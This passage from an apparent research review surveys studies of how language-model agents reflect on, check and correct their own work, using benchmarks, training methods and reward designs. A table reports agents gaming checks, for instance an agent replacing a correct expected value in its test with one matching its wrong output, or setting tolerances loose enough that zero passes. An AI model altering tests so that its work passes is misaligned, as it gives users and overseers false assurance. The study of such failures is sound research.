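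Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not separate the effect of the advice from that of the old code and the judge's explanation. A third condition, with the code and the explanation but no written advice, would separate them. In Ye and colleagues' study, a model's summary was no better than the record it summarized, so the advice may have contributed little here too.

### From a diagnosis to a different action

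A correct diagnosis doesn't help if the agent would do the same thing with a different one. Nemkova and Indukuri (2026), in *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, tried to isolate the step from diagnosis to action in forecasts of armed conflict. Llama 3.3 70B predicted whether deaths over the next 14 days would exceed 130% of their recent level. The model reviewed each forecast before anyone knew the outcome, so their "self-reflection" is closer to intrinsic self-correction than to learning from a failed attempt.

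They compared six conditions on 310 cases from five countries. In the most elaborate condition, the model chose a label for the main problem in its evidence, and a fixed rule matched each label to an action. For example, if sources conflicted, the model compared them one by one, and if the evidence was inconsistent over time, it gave more weight to recent evidence. The score is F1, which combines precision P (the share of predicted escalations that happened) with recall R (the share of actual escalations that the model predicted): F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

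| Condition | F1 |
|---|---|
| Forecast without review | 0.278 |
| Review without set questions | 0.297 |
| Review with five diagnostic questions | 0.296 |
| Questions and labels, but one action for every problem | 0.304 |
| Questions, with a random label choosing the action | 0.338 |
| Questions, with the model's label choosing the action | 0.379 |

Neither the diagnostic questions nor the labels alone raised the score. It rose when different labels led to different actions, and about half of that rise remained when the labels were random. With GPT-4o, random labels scored slightly higher than the model's own (0.345 versus 0.328). Making the model do something different may matter more than whether its diagnosis is correct.

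The evidence that the rules improved the forecasts is weak. Few of the differences between conditions are statistically significant. Escalation occurred in 65 of the 310 cases, so a program that always predicted it would have an F1 of 0.347, higher than every condition except the best. The rules mostly made the model predict escalation more often. Recall rose from 39% to 68%, while precision, calculated from the published scores, rose only from about 22% to 26%. On 12 other countries, forecasts made with the rules scored 0.280 and those made with an ordinary review scored 0.290.

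### Training agents to reflect

Training might help agents that are poor at diagnosing their own failures. In *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026) first tested whether agents on WebShop could usefully judge their own progress. Asking them to estimate it before each action lowered success from 57.4% to 53.5% for a DeepSeek model and from 42.8% to 36.3% for GPT-5.1. In one case, the agent treated a colour as already selected when it was only available. Success rose to 59.6% and 47.3% when the prompt included examples in which the model had judged progress in past attempts, knowing how each one ended. Examples with made-up progress figures gave 57.8% and 45.3%, so some of the improvement came simply from having examples.

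Ma and colleagues then trained small models on this kind of hindsight. The agent estimates its progress while it acts and again once it knows the outcome. It earns rewards for steps that advanced the task and for first estimates that match the later ones. On WebShop, this raised success by 6 to 12 points over the same training without hindsight, depending on model size.

Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, trained an agent to recover from errors within a trial, such as a tool that times out or returns a fault. They started from Qwen3-8B and trained it in three stages:

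1. They built 557 simulated environments and inserted realistic tool errors. Nine models attempted the tasks, and an analysing model compared successful and failed attempts to extract short recovery rules.
2. They used the rules to create training examples. Some restarted a failed attempt just before its first mistake, some restarted it from the beginning, and others inserted a correction from a simulated user. They kept only continuations that completed the task, and deleted the rule from the prompt so that the model would learn to recover without it.
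3. They used reinforcement learning on tasks with and without errors. The model also scored each token of its own output with and without the relevant rule in the prompt, and training favoured tokens that the rule made more probable.

Qwen3-8B averaged 58.6 across five tests of tool use after Agent-Reflex training, compared with 40.2 without the training and 44.7 with Reflexion. The two methods differ in more than how they reflect. Agent-Reflex changes the model's parameters and also gives it a great deal of practice with tools, while Reflexion doesn't change the parameters. Agent-World, which trains the same base model in simulated environments without lessons from failures, scored 53.6.

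To see which parts mattered, Dong and colleagues removed one at a time and tested the agent on two sets of tasks with unreliable tools and users:

| Version | τ²-Bench with errors | VitaBench with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Complete training | 45.9 | 12.3 |
| Without restarts before the first mistake | 41.3 | 8.9 |
| Without restarts from the beginning | 42.4 | 10.2 |
| Without simulated user corrections | 43.0 | 10.9 |
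| Without token scoring | 43.7 | 9.5 |
| Token scoring without confidence weights | 44.5 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 20.2 | 4.4 |

Practice at continuing from just before a mistake mattered most, but removing it reduced the 25.7-point gain on τ²-Bench by only 4.6 points. Dong and colleagues did not remove all the recovery examples at once, so the total contribution of learning from failures is unknown. NoisyAgent, an earlier method that exposes the agent to errors during training but rewards only the final result, scored 37.6 on τ²-Bench and 14.2 on VitaBench. Much of the benefit may therefore come from practising under unreliable conditions, without explicit lessons about what went wrong.

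## How well coding agents check their own work

An agent that can run code can check its work by writing and running a test instead of just rereading what it wrote. The test result comes from outside the model, but the agent chooses what to test and what result to expect, so a misunderstanding of the task can carry over into the test. For example, if the agent tests a fix for Django's date bug only on the year "69", even an accurate result is weak evidence that the fix is right.

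Studies from the second half of 2026 found that agents almost always run such checks. The errors the checks expose are usually real, but a passing check is much less reliable as evidence that the work is correct.

### Scoring the first candidate

The outcome of a trial doesn't show how good the agent's checks were, because an agent that submits a wrong solution may have missed the error or found it and failed to fix it. In September 2026, Luo and colleagues separated these cases by scoring each solution at the moment the agent first had something complete to check. They ran ten models three times on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench 2.1, which an agent completes by typing commands. All ten used the same harness, whose prompt does not tell the model to check its work. The analysis had four steps:

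1. Three language models read each trajectory, without its final score, and marked the tool call after which the environment first held a complete candidate.
2. They recorded whether the agent then checked the candidate, and whether its first round of checks exposed an error. A statement that the work looked correct did not count as a check.
3. Software replayed the recorded commands up to the marked point in a fresh environment.
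4. The benchmark's own tests scored the result.

In one trial, the agent had to complete a proof that n + m = m + n in Coq, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Its first complete proof did not compile, and the error message identified the faulty line. The agent rewrote that part, and the proof compiled. The check worked well because the Coq compiler is close to a sound verifier, meaning one that accepts only correct proofs.

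The agents checked 99.5% of their candidates. Applying the average rates to 100 candidates gives roughly these counts:

| | First check exposed an error | First check exposed no error |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong candidate (68) | 42 | 26 |
| Right candidate (32) | 3 | 29 |

The checks detected 61.4% of the incorrect candidates. The errors they reported were real 92.7% of the time, because they seldom raised a false alarm on a correct candidate, but only 51.5% of the candidates that passed were correct. There were about twice as many incorrect candidates as correct ones, so those the checks missed made up almost half of the candidates that passed. A pass was still somewhat informative, since only 32% of all candidates were correct.

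Agents repaired 49.4% of the errors they detected, which would add about 20 correct solutions per 100 tasks to the original 32. Measured accuracy rose by more than that, 25.4 points on average, from 31.9% to 57.3%. The rest of the gain must come from wrong candidates that the first check did not expose. Luo and colleagues classified only the first round of checks, so a later check or edit could have fixed those candidates. The checks were therefore unreliable, but so many first candidates were wrong that fixing even a third of them raised accuracy substantially.

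More capable models were not better at exposing their own errors. GPT-5.5's checks exposed 49.6% of its wrong candidate solutions, compared with 69.8% for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. A likely reason is that GPT-5.5's remaining mistakes were harder to find. But GPT-5.5 repaired 75.5% of its exposed errors, while Qwen3.5-9B repaired 23.7%. Some of the unrepaired errors may have gone unnoticed, because the labelling rules counted an error as exposed if the output visibly contradicted the task, even if the agent overlooked it.

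### Training on a model's own candidates

Training a small model on a stronger model's trajectories is one way to teach it to check its work. But in those trajectories the stronger model checks its own candidates, whose mistakes may differ from the small model's. Luo and colleagues therefore let each small model work until it had a complete candidate, then handed the same conversation and environment to GLM-5.2. They added an instruction for GLM-5.2 to check the candidate against the task, repair any fault and check again.

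They kept only the trials that ended in a correct solution, removed the added instruction and trained the small model on GLM-5.2's part alone. They call this Student-Conditioned Verification Distillation (distillation means training one model on another's output). For comparison, they trained the same models on complete GLM-5.2 trajectories for the same tasks, with about 7,500 examples per model. The share of tasks solved in one trial was:

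| | Before training | Complete GLM-5.2 trajectories | GLM-5.2 takes over at the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.1, Qwen3.5-9B | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| TerminalBench 2.1, Qwen3.5-27B | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| TerminalBench 2.1, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 36.1% | 59.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.5-27B | 70.5% | 64.1% | 72.7% |
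| SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 65.7% | 53.5% | 70.0% |

The training tasks did not resemble the real bug reports in SWE-bench Verified. Training on complete trajectories lowered all three models' scores on this benchmark, whereas the new method lowered one model's score by about two points and raised the other two.

Better checking accounts for only part of the gain on TerminalBench. Of the 12.7-point average improvement, 7.2 points came after the first candidate and 5.5 came from better first candidates, although the training never covered how to write a first candidate. The breakdown doesn't separate finding errors from repairing them.

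To test whether it matters which model writes the candidates that GLM-5.2 checks, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on four sets of examples that differed only in who wrote the candidates. Qwen3.5-9B scored 33.3% when trained with its own candidates and 29.2% when trained with GLM-5.2's. The difference supports the researchers' reasoning, but it is not much larger than the variation between their three runs.

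### Building on errors that nobody reports

A wrong solution does more damage if the agent goes on to build on it. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 73 tasks based on how real software features grew over time, each with 2 to 10 stages. In one task, the agent adds a function that starts a run, then a function that also waits for the run to finish, then support for file input. Ten agents worked through the stages in one continuous session. Hidden tests scored the code after each stage, but the agent did not see the result and had to continue from its existing code.

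The agents passed the first stage 62.7% of the time, but the whole feature worked only 28.5% of the time. When every earlier stage had passed, the next one passed about 70% of the time. For a feature with the average 3.6 stages, that rate alone would lower success from 62.7% to about 25%, so the fall does not by itself show that errors spread from one stage to the next.

The difference in agents' pass rates after a pass and after a failure is better evidence that errors spread. Agents passed the tests of a stage's new behaviour 70.2% of the time if they had passed the previous stage, and 22.6% if they had failed it. When Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same task, the figures were 72.6% and 29.0%, so harder stages do not explain the gap. Weaker agents may still be more likely to fail both stages, which could contribute to it.

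In 94.9% of stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. It noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them. These agents therefore had more trouble with detection than with repair, whereas the terminal agents had about as much trouble with repair as with detection. An earlier error may be harder to find because the next request draws attention to new behaviour, and the agents' tests rarely rechecked earlier stages.

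*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) studied longer sequences of 20 requests on the same code, each in a new conversation. Ten models completed an average of 51% of the sequences. Three of the models also attempted the same request both on code that contained the model's own undetected mistake and on the human developers' correct code. Failure rates were 9 to 19 percentage points higher on the faulty code, though for one model the difference could be due to chance.

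A typical mistake was to break something that already worked. GPT-5.6 had to change some functions that it had written for an earlier request. It searched the project's history for behaviour it needed to preserve, found that the functions were new and decided that nothing depended on them. It then redesigned them, which made two hidden tests for the earlier request fail.

The agents did better when they were told that their work had failed. Cuadron and Gupta told them after each failed request only that verification had failed, and allowed one repair. The share of completed sequences rose from 51% to 59%. Because the message came from hidden tests, it acted like an oracle label and kept the agents from needlessly revising correct answers. However, the share of sequences in which the agent broke a test that had been passing also rose, by 3 to 9 points.

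A review by another model was not a reliable substitute for that message. Each of the ten models reviewed 2,180 implementations, half of them wrong, and their verdicts were right 53% of the time on average. The lenient reviewers accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations, and the strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

### Why a passing test means so little at the end

Coding agents usually report a request as done once their tests pass. In the sequences of 20 requests, they ran tests before 97% of submissions. Submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests almost as often as submissions overall (8.3% versus 8.6%). Wang and colleagues also found a small difference. Stages that ended with the agent passing a test it had written passed the hidden tests for new behaviour 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.4% of all stages. When the previous stage had failed,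 only 24.5% of the stages that ended with such a pass were correct.

These figures look worse than those for terminal agents, where passing a check raised the chance that the work was correct by about 20 percentage points. The timing of the check probably explains much of the difference. Luo and colleagues looked at the first check of a new candidate, when many simple errors remained. By the time an agent submits, it has often edited its code until the tests pass, so a pass no longer distinguishes good submissions from bad ones. The tests may still have been useful during editing, even if their final result barely predicts whether the submission is correct.

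### How self-made checks go wrong

Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, classified the faults in agents' checks. Their tasks involved finite element analysis, which calculates things like how a structure bends by dividing it into small pieces. Code for this can run normally and give plausible but wrong numbers. The researchers examined 249 submissions that failed independent tests, and all of the agents had checked their work in some way. One submission could have several weaknesses:

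| Weakness | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests left out relevant cases | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a solver only on a regular cube, and it failed on a distorted shape |
| Tests covered only general properties | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 relied on properties such as the symmetry of a matrix, which wrong values can also have |
| The test and the code shared an error | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material parameter in the same way in both |
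| The agent changed the test to fit the code | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its wrong output |
| The agent edited the code after its last test | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna submitted a late change that produced impossible negative values |
| The test was too lenient | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected movement, so an answer of zero would have passed |

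These shares cover only failed submissions. Successful agents may also have tested only a cube, so the table does not show how much each weakness raises the risk of failure.

Adding tests does not help if they all rest on the same assumption. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this confirmatory self-testing in *VerifierBench*. They had agents write programs that judge whether any proposed solution to a task is valid. On 222 tasks, the programs written by 19 models rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones.

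For one Django bug, the agent's program rejected changes to a certain kind of file, although valid fixes could include them. The agent tested the program with a correct patch to a different file, and the patch passed. Testing more patches to that same file would not have revealed the problem, and neither would testing wrong patches, because the program was supposed to reject those.

The same thing can happen when an agent tests its own solution. With the cutoff of 50, "69" and "94" both give the right century, and so would any other year from 70 to 99. To find the error, the agent has to test a year such as "60", where its rule and the web standard disagree, and work out the expected answer from the standard instead of from the patch.

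Agents' own tests can address every requirement and still miss errors. Wang and colleagues examined 60 stages in which such tests passed but the hidden tests failed. The agents had access to the information they needed in all 60, since the written specifications stated or implied the correct behaviour in 46 and it followed from the existing code in the other 14.

Some agents see a test fail and leave the failure unfixed. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing self-made test, the agent attributed the failure to an unrelated or older problem. It had run the same test on the code it started from in only 23 of those 321 stages, though doing so would have shown whether the failure was already there. Some of these explanations were probably right, since 45.2% of the stages that ended with a failing test passed the hidden tests for new behaviour.

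An agent may also submit its work without a usable result. Yin and colleagues describe eight programs that agents submitted without ever seeing them accept a valid solution. All eight rejected every valid solution in the hidden tests. One of the agents had used up its allotted test runs and acknowledged that its testing was incomplete.

Hamdi and colleagues tried to prevent shared errors by having a second model do the testing. The tester received the task and a compiled version of the program, but not the source code or the coder's conversation. It kept its tests from one version to the next, and only the tester could approve a submission. With GPT-6 Astra writing the code and Claude Fable 5.1 testing it, 92.9% of submissions were correct. When each model wrote the code alone in a single response, without running anything, the scores were 82.4% and 87.1%.

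In one trial, the tester moved the whole boundary of an object by the same amount and found that a point inside did not move with it. This exposed a faulty formula, so checking a general property can be valuable if the agent doesn't rely on that check alone. But the experiment doesn't show how much separating coding from testing helped, because the researchers did not run either model as a single agent that could test and revise its own code.

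### What labels from language models can establish

These studies used hidden tests to determine whether the code was right. It is harder to measure whether an agent noticed an error or why its check failed, and the researchers relied mostly on language models to label the trajectories.

Such labels are most reliable for events visible in the record. A human reviewer who did not see the labels agreed with 56 of the 60 labels for whether an agent had noticed an earlier failure. The 94.9% figure may therefore be off by several points, but agents are unlikely to have noticed most of their errors. The evidence for the terminal study's labels is weaker. On 20 human-reviewed trajectories, the three labelling models were right 77% to 87% of the time. All three chose the same first candidate in 74% of trajectories. A mistake in that choice also affects the later figures, because if the marked point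 is too late, the agent may already have repaired the error.

Labels for the causes of failures are less certain. On a sample from an earlier round of their study, Cuadron and Gupta had two models choose the main cause of each failure from 17 options, and the models agreed 55% of the time. In the main study, a second model reran 1,733 failures that the first had left unlabelled or blamed on the benchmark. It confirmed a problem with the hidden tests in 795 cases and found a mistake by the agent in 743. Reading the record was often not enough to tell whether the agent or the benchmark had caused a failure.

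For the finite-element failures, three models chose identical sets of labels in only 104 of 249 cases, and a fourth model decided the rest. The models also had the correct program and knew that the submission had failed, which can make a missing test look more obviously important than it was. Even labels they agreed on could be wrong, since similar models can make the same mistake. Researchers can find out whether a better check would have prevented a failure only by supplying one and running the agent again.

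## When a critique step leaves the output unchanged

If an agent submits the same patch after a review as before it, the review may have confirmed a correct patch or missed a fault in a wrong one. The three-quarters of GSM8K answers that GPT-3.5 kept in Huang and colleagues' test, for example, include both right and wrong ones. A review can also change the wording or a number and leave the fault in place, which is easy to mistake for progress. The Django date bug illustrates five cases:

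| What happened | With the date bug | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| The answer was right and the critic approved it | The patch compares with the current year, and the critic accepts it | Hidden tests pass before and after |
| The answer was wrong and the critic missed the fault | The patch sets the cutoff at 50, and the critic tries only "69" | Hidden tests fail, and the critique mentions no fault |
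| The critic was right but the model did not follow | The critic explains that no fixed cutoff can work, and the model keeps 50 | The critique names the real fault, and the patch stays the same |
| The text changed but the fault remained | The model moves the cutoff from 50 to 55 | The patch differs, but the same tests fail |
| Details changed but the main decision did not | The model renames variables and adds comments, and keeps its fixed cutoff | A list of the main decisions is the same before and after |

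To tell these cases apart, a developer needs the draft and the critique as well as the final version.

For wrong drafts, these records also show where the process fails. Let *d* be the share of wrong drafts in which the critic identifies the real fault, *u* the share of those in which the model then tries to fix it, and *s* the share of those attempts that succeed. Leaving aside lucky repairs of faults the critic never identified, the correction rate is

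r = d × u × s

If a critic detects 70% of wrong drafts, the model acts on 70% of those critiques, and 70% of the resulting revisions are correct, only about 34% of wrong drafts end up right. A better critic may raise only the detection rate, so it helps little if the model ignores critiques or can't write a better answer.

### Checks that confirm the answer

Kang and colleagues found that over 90% of reflections by reasoning models confirmed the answer the model already had. They collected 3,427 solutions to maths problems from each of eight models and compared the first candidate answer in each solution with the last. The text after the first candidate took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models checked more on easy problems than on hard ones, where mistakes were more likely.

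In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) suggest that models keep checking answers they don't change because those answers differ from their first guess. They estimated a model's first guess by having it answer each question 64 times without reasoning. In the half of cases where that guess was further from the reasoned answer, the reasoning was 21% to 43% longer than in the other half. In one example, DeepSeek-R1's first guess at a count was 2, and it kept rechecking after its reasoning reached the correct answer, 3.

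In one experiment, deleting the question from the prompt as soon as a 14-billion-parameter model reached its first answer shortened the remaining reasoning by 31% to 53%, while accuracy stayed about the same. This suggests that much of the rechecking was probably triggered by the conflict with the first guess rather than by a fault in the reasoning.

Checks that rarely change an answer can still be worth having. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to recognise candidate answers and used it to stop Qwen3-8B at the first one. This saved 29.9% of the tokens, but accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, so there were about a quarter more wrong answers. They also tested a version in which a second small model predicted from the question whether further checking would help and, if so, allowed up to three candidates. That version saved 24.5% of the tokens, and accuracy fell by 2.9 points instead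 of 3.8.

Models improve when they train on long solutions full of checking, which is odd if checking fixes so little. To find out why, Kang and colleagues took correct solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B in which the right answer appeared more than six times. They made six versions of each solution, cutting it at the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, and had the model that wrote it add a closing answer after each cut. This gave six training sets of 28 million tokens each.

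Models trained on solutions cut at the sixth candidate answer scored 4.05 points higher than models trained on solutions cut at the first. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and later corrections for only 0.3. The longer solutions covered about half as many problems, so the gain did not come from seeing more problems. Kang and colleagues suggest that repeated checking exposes a model to several ways of solving the same problem.

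They also varied the share of training solutions in which a wrong candidate was followed by a right one, from none to all. Training on more of these corrections did not teach the models to correct themselves more often. The chance that a right candidate followed a wrong one stayed at 5% to 6% for a Llama model and about 4% for a Qwen model. Accuracy differed by at most 1.7 points, with no trend.

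The study measures self-correction only in what a model writes after its first candidate answer. If a model notices a slip halfway through a derivation and fixes it, the fix counts toward the accuracy of the first answer. Some of the improvement in first answers may therefore come from better correction along the way. The results show that reasoning models seldom change a finished answer, but not how often they correct mistakes before reaching one.

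### Errors that the critic misses

A critic may approve a wrong answer because it lacks the knowledge to see the error, or because it has that knowledge but doesn't use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by showing 14 open models the same error both in the user's message and in the model's own reply, which the model then continued. In Tsui's example, a model corrects a user who gives 3 as the answer to 1 + 1, but when the 3 is in its own reply, it stops without correcting it.

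Tsui used 286 trivial questions of this kind, 1,313 GSM8K solutions with an inserted error, and 448 flawed solutions that language models had written. None of the 14 models was a reasoning model. The measure was

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

The models' average blind spot was 64.5%. This is the relative drop in accuracy when the error is the model's own instead of the user's, not the share of errors that the models missed. For example, a model that reached the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 28.4% of the time after its own would have a blind spot of 64.5%.

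Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. Qwen3-14B's accuracy with its reasoning mode off rose from 11.7% to 86.8%, slightly above its 84.3% with the mode on. Most models were therefore capable of correcting these errors.

Tsui traces the problem to training data. People who write example answers leave out their false starts, so the examples rarely show anyone noticing a mistake and fixing it. In five ordinary training sets, the median example contained no words such as "wait" or "however". In two sets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. After Llama-3.1-8B was trained on 5,306 examples from one of these two sets, its blind spot shrank by 76%, but it still recovered from errors in its own replies only 23% to 62% of the time, depending on the test.

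Tsui also recorded the internal activity of two small models at the end of the error, and averaged the difference between when the error was the model's own and when it came from a user. Subtracting this difference while a model processed its own error made it correct the error more often, as if a user had made it. The word "Wait" hardly shifted the activity in that direction, so it seems to work in another way.

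These findings apply less well to the mistakes models make in normal use. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the models as a user's. The models then fixed only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, perhaps because they lacked the knowledge to recognize the rest. Moving a draft into a fresh prompt before a review, as many harnesses do, may therefore expose only a small share of such errors.

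The test also can't show whether "Wait" leads a model to change correct answers to wrong ones, because every item contains an error. In actual use most drafts may be correct, and Laban and colleagues' experiment with "Are you sure?" suggests that a prompt to reconsider would make some of them wrong.

Tsui found little or no blind spot in reasoning models. This fits the idea that they correct many mistakes before they reach a first answer, a stage that Kang and colleagues left out of their count. But the terminal agents that Luo and colleagues studied almost always checked their work and still missed many of their errors.

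### Correct critiques that the model does not follow

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how models respond to near-ideal feedback. A model answered a question, and if it was wrong, feedback came from GPT-4.1 mini, which could see the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution. Software masked the final answer wherever it appeared in the feedback. The model then tried again with all its earlier attempts and the feedback in view, for up to ten rounds.

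With the feedback, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on a set of competition maths problems, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answers were wrong. But every model levelled off below the accuracy it would have reached by using all the sound feedback. The best models ended 15 to 25 points short on the competition problems and 3 to 8 points short on graduate-level science questions.

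To find out why, the researchers had o4-mini classify Claude 3.7's remaining errors. It attributed 62.8% to 100% of them to a failure to incorporate clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to faulty feedback. The percentage varied with the task and with whether Claude used extended reasoning. Human reviewers agreed with 96% of the labels they checked. These percentages cover only the errors that remained after ten rounds, so they don't mean that Claude failed to use most of the feedback it received.

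Some of this resistance looks like models repeating earlier answers. On multiple-choice questions, a program could find the right option by trying each one, yet the models often returned to the same one or two wrong options. The researchers sampled 25 new answers each round and discarded those the model had already given. This raised accuracy, but not to the level the feedback should have allowed.

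Some of this resistance may be a lack of ability. In one task, the models had to multiply ordinary five-digit numbers using the rules of base 16, and none scored above 20%. A model can accept that a step is wrong and still be unable to carry it out correctly. The label "resistance" covers both failure to accept the critique, which lowers *u* in the correction rate, and inability to act on it, which lowers *s*.

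The two versions of *Feedback Friction* differ on whether confidence explains models' resistance to correction. In the earlier version, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues measured confidence as the average token probability of the first response and found no link with later improvement. In the version published at NeurIPS, they measured it by semantic entropy and found that models did resist correction on questions where they were confident.

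Semantic entropy comes from sampling several answers to one question and grouping those that mean the same thing. If p_c is the share of answers in group c, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_c log p_c

The entropy of a model's sampled answers is 0 when they all agree and rises as they spread out. A model can be certain of its answer and still vary its wording, which would lower the token probabilities but not affect the entropy. Entropy is therefore closer than token probability to what "confidence in an answer" usually means. But a model that gives the same answer in almost every sample is likely to give it again after feedback, whatever the cause. Low entropy therefore predicts which errors will persist, but it doesn't prove that confidence makes them persist.

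Resistance to feedback is much less common when the task is to repair a flawed response. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model successfully used the feedback on 95.6% of responses with artificial faults, and a small model on 77.9%. On responses with natural faults, the rates were 89% and 53%. Repairing a response may require only a change to the text, while correcting a wrong answer to a competition problem may require a new line of reasoning.

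### New text with the same fault

A second attempt can look different and fail for the same reason. In the trick-question study by Weatherhead and colleagues, 85.4% of the failed replacements had the same kind of fault as before. Many of these repeats would have occurred by chance because a few faults were very common. When the researchers shuffled the faults among the failed replacements, 74.7% still matched. The difference of about 11 points is the evidence that models repeat their own faults.

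The figure also leaves out the replacements that succeeded. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, so roughly 27% of the replacements passed. Only failed questions went back for another attempt, so no model could spoil a valid one. The gain from an unaided review would therefore be smaller.

Much of the improvement may have come from the extra attempt. In one condition, the model replaced the failed questions without writing any reflection, and it did about as well as when it reflected in keywords or instructions. Only explaining the failure did better, by about one additional question. Failed retries repeated the earlier fault 88.8% of the time without reflection and 84.4% of the time after an explanation, so writing about the fault did little to prevent it.

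A critique step can leave the output unchanged when the model relies on the same false belief both times. In one example, o4-mini was told not to use questions that were already in the test. It chose a well-known riddle about lily pads, wrongly reasoning that the riddle was not in the test. On its second attempt, it took the rule into account again, but gave the same justification and chose the same riddle.

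Three language models graded the questions, and a question failed if any of them rejected it on any requirement. Their agreement with people was moderate, with a kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. A grader that tends to find the same fault everywhere will also make repeats look more common. The shuffled comparison removes part of that bias, which is another reason to prefer the 11-point difference to the 85% figure.

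### Changed details and the same decision

A critique can improve the details of a piece of work without changing the most important decision. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) reports five runs in which an agent using GPT-6.1 Sol chose a research question, carried out the study and wrote a paper. In each run, the agent wrote 15 to 17 candidate questions and sent its top five to a critic, GPT-6 Astra. The critic did not see the agent's scores or know which question the agent preferred.

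Over the five runs, the critic made 119 points, and the agent adopted 89 of them at least in part. The agent never changed its chosen question, but in every run it changed how it compared or measured things. In a study of Swiss crops, the agent had planned to calibrate and validate its method against the same computer-made map. The critic objected that both steps would share the map's errors, and the agent switched to farmers' declarations of what they grew.

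The critic seems to have had no effect if we look only at the topics, but a large effect if we count the points the agent adopted. The agent's instructions partly explain this, because they prohibited it from adopting or rejecting a question based on the critic's rankings or any new topics the critic proposed. The agent could still change its scores in response to other criticism, but these rules removed the most direct way for the critic to change its choice. The agent's first choice may also have been the best of the five, but Fujimura had no independent ranking to test this.

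A later review in the same runs did change a main conclusion. The reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, reran each study from its records before the agent revised the paper. In a wetlands study, it pointed out that shuffled data had produced changes as large as those from the real data. The agent then rewrote its main result to state that the study had not established the effect. The reviewer had results to cite, whereas the critic had commented before the main study began.

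### How training can teach a model not to revise

Suppose a model answers each question twice in training and earns one point for each right answer. It earns two points if it gets the first answer right and repeats it, but only one if it starts wrong and corrects itself. The easiest way to earn more is to improve the first answer and then copy it, so training can produce a model that never makes a real revision.

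In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) use the term "behaviour collapse" for cases where a critique step leaves the output unchanged. They found that models trained on examples of successful corrections learned to make few changes or none. The mistakes in these examples may also differ from the model's own.

Their method, SCoRe, has the model learn from its own attempts in two stages:

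1. The model earns rewards only for its second answer, and a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. It can't gain much by improving the first answer, so it has to learn to make useful changes.
2. The model earns rewards for both answers, and the second answer also earns a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁). Here r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive number. Correcting a mistake earns α, spoiling a right answer costs α, and an answer that stays right or stays wrong earns no bonus.

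On competition maths problems, Gemini 1.5 Flash changed as follows:

| Share of all problems | Before SCoRe | After SCoRe |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 52.6% | 60.0% |
| Second answer right | 41.4% | 64.4% |
| Wrong, then right | 4.6% | 5.8% |
| Right, then wrong | 15.8% | 1.4% |

SCoRe turned a loss of 11.2 points between the first and second answers into a gain of 4.4. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. SCoRe kept the model from copying every answer, but the model mostly learned when to leave an answer alone. On a programming test, Gemini 1.0 Pro's second attempt gained 3.0 points before SCoRe and 12.2 after it.

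The bonus could teach a model to give a wrong first answer and then earn credit for correcting it. First answers became more accurate, so this does not seem to have happened. The rewards depended on known answers, so SCoRe also relies on outside feedback during training.

*ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives each of the four outcomes its own reward. The reward is 1.0 for correcting a wrong answer, −1.0 for making a right answer wrong, 0.6 for keeping a right answer, and −0.1 for leaving a wrong answer wrong. Raising the penalty for leaving a wrong answer wrong from 0 to 0.1 led to more corrections, but at 0.4 the model corrected fewer mistakes and changed more right answers to wrong ones.

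Between the two answers, the model receives a message that challenges its answer, supports it or asks for verification. These messages come from templates and contain nothing about the problem, so the model can't learn to trust their tone and has to examine its own reasoning. Xu and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions in chemistry, biology and earth science, and added its parts one at a time for Qwen3.5-9B:

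| Version | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong | Accuracy after the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.8% | 2.7% | 45.4% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 3.9% | 3.7% | 45.0% |
| Reward for each kind of change | 7.5% | 3.3% | 50.1% |
| Adjusted rewards, with more weight on the second answer | 8.1% | 1.7% | 53.0% |
| A second model settles the final answer | 13.5% | 4.6% | 55.6% |

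Rewarding only the final answer made the model change its answers more often, both from wrong to right and from right to wrong, and the effects cancelled out. With separate rewards, the two kinds of change no longer rose together. For the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, the complete method raised accuracy from 38.2% to 51.5%.

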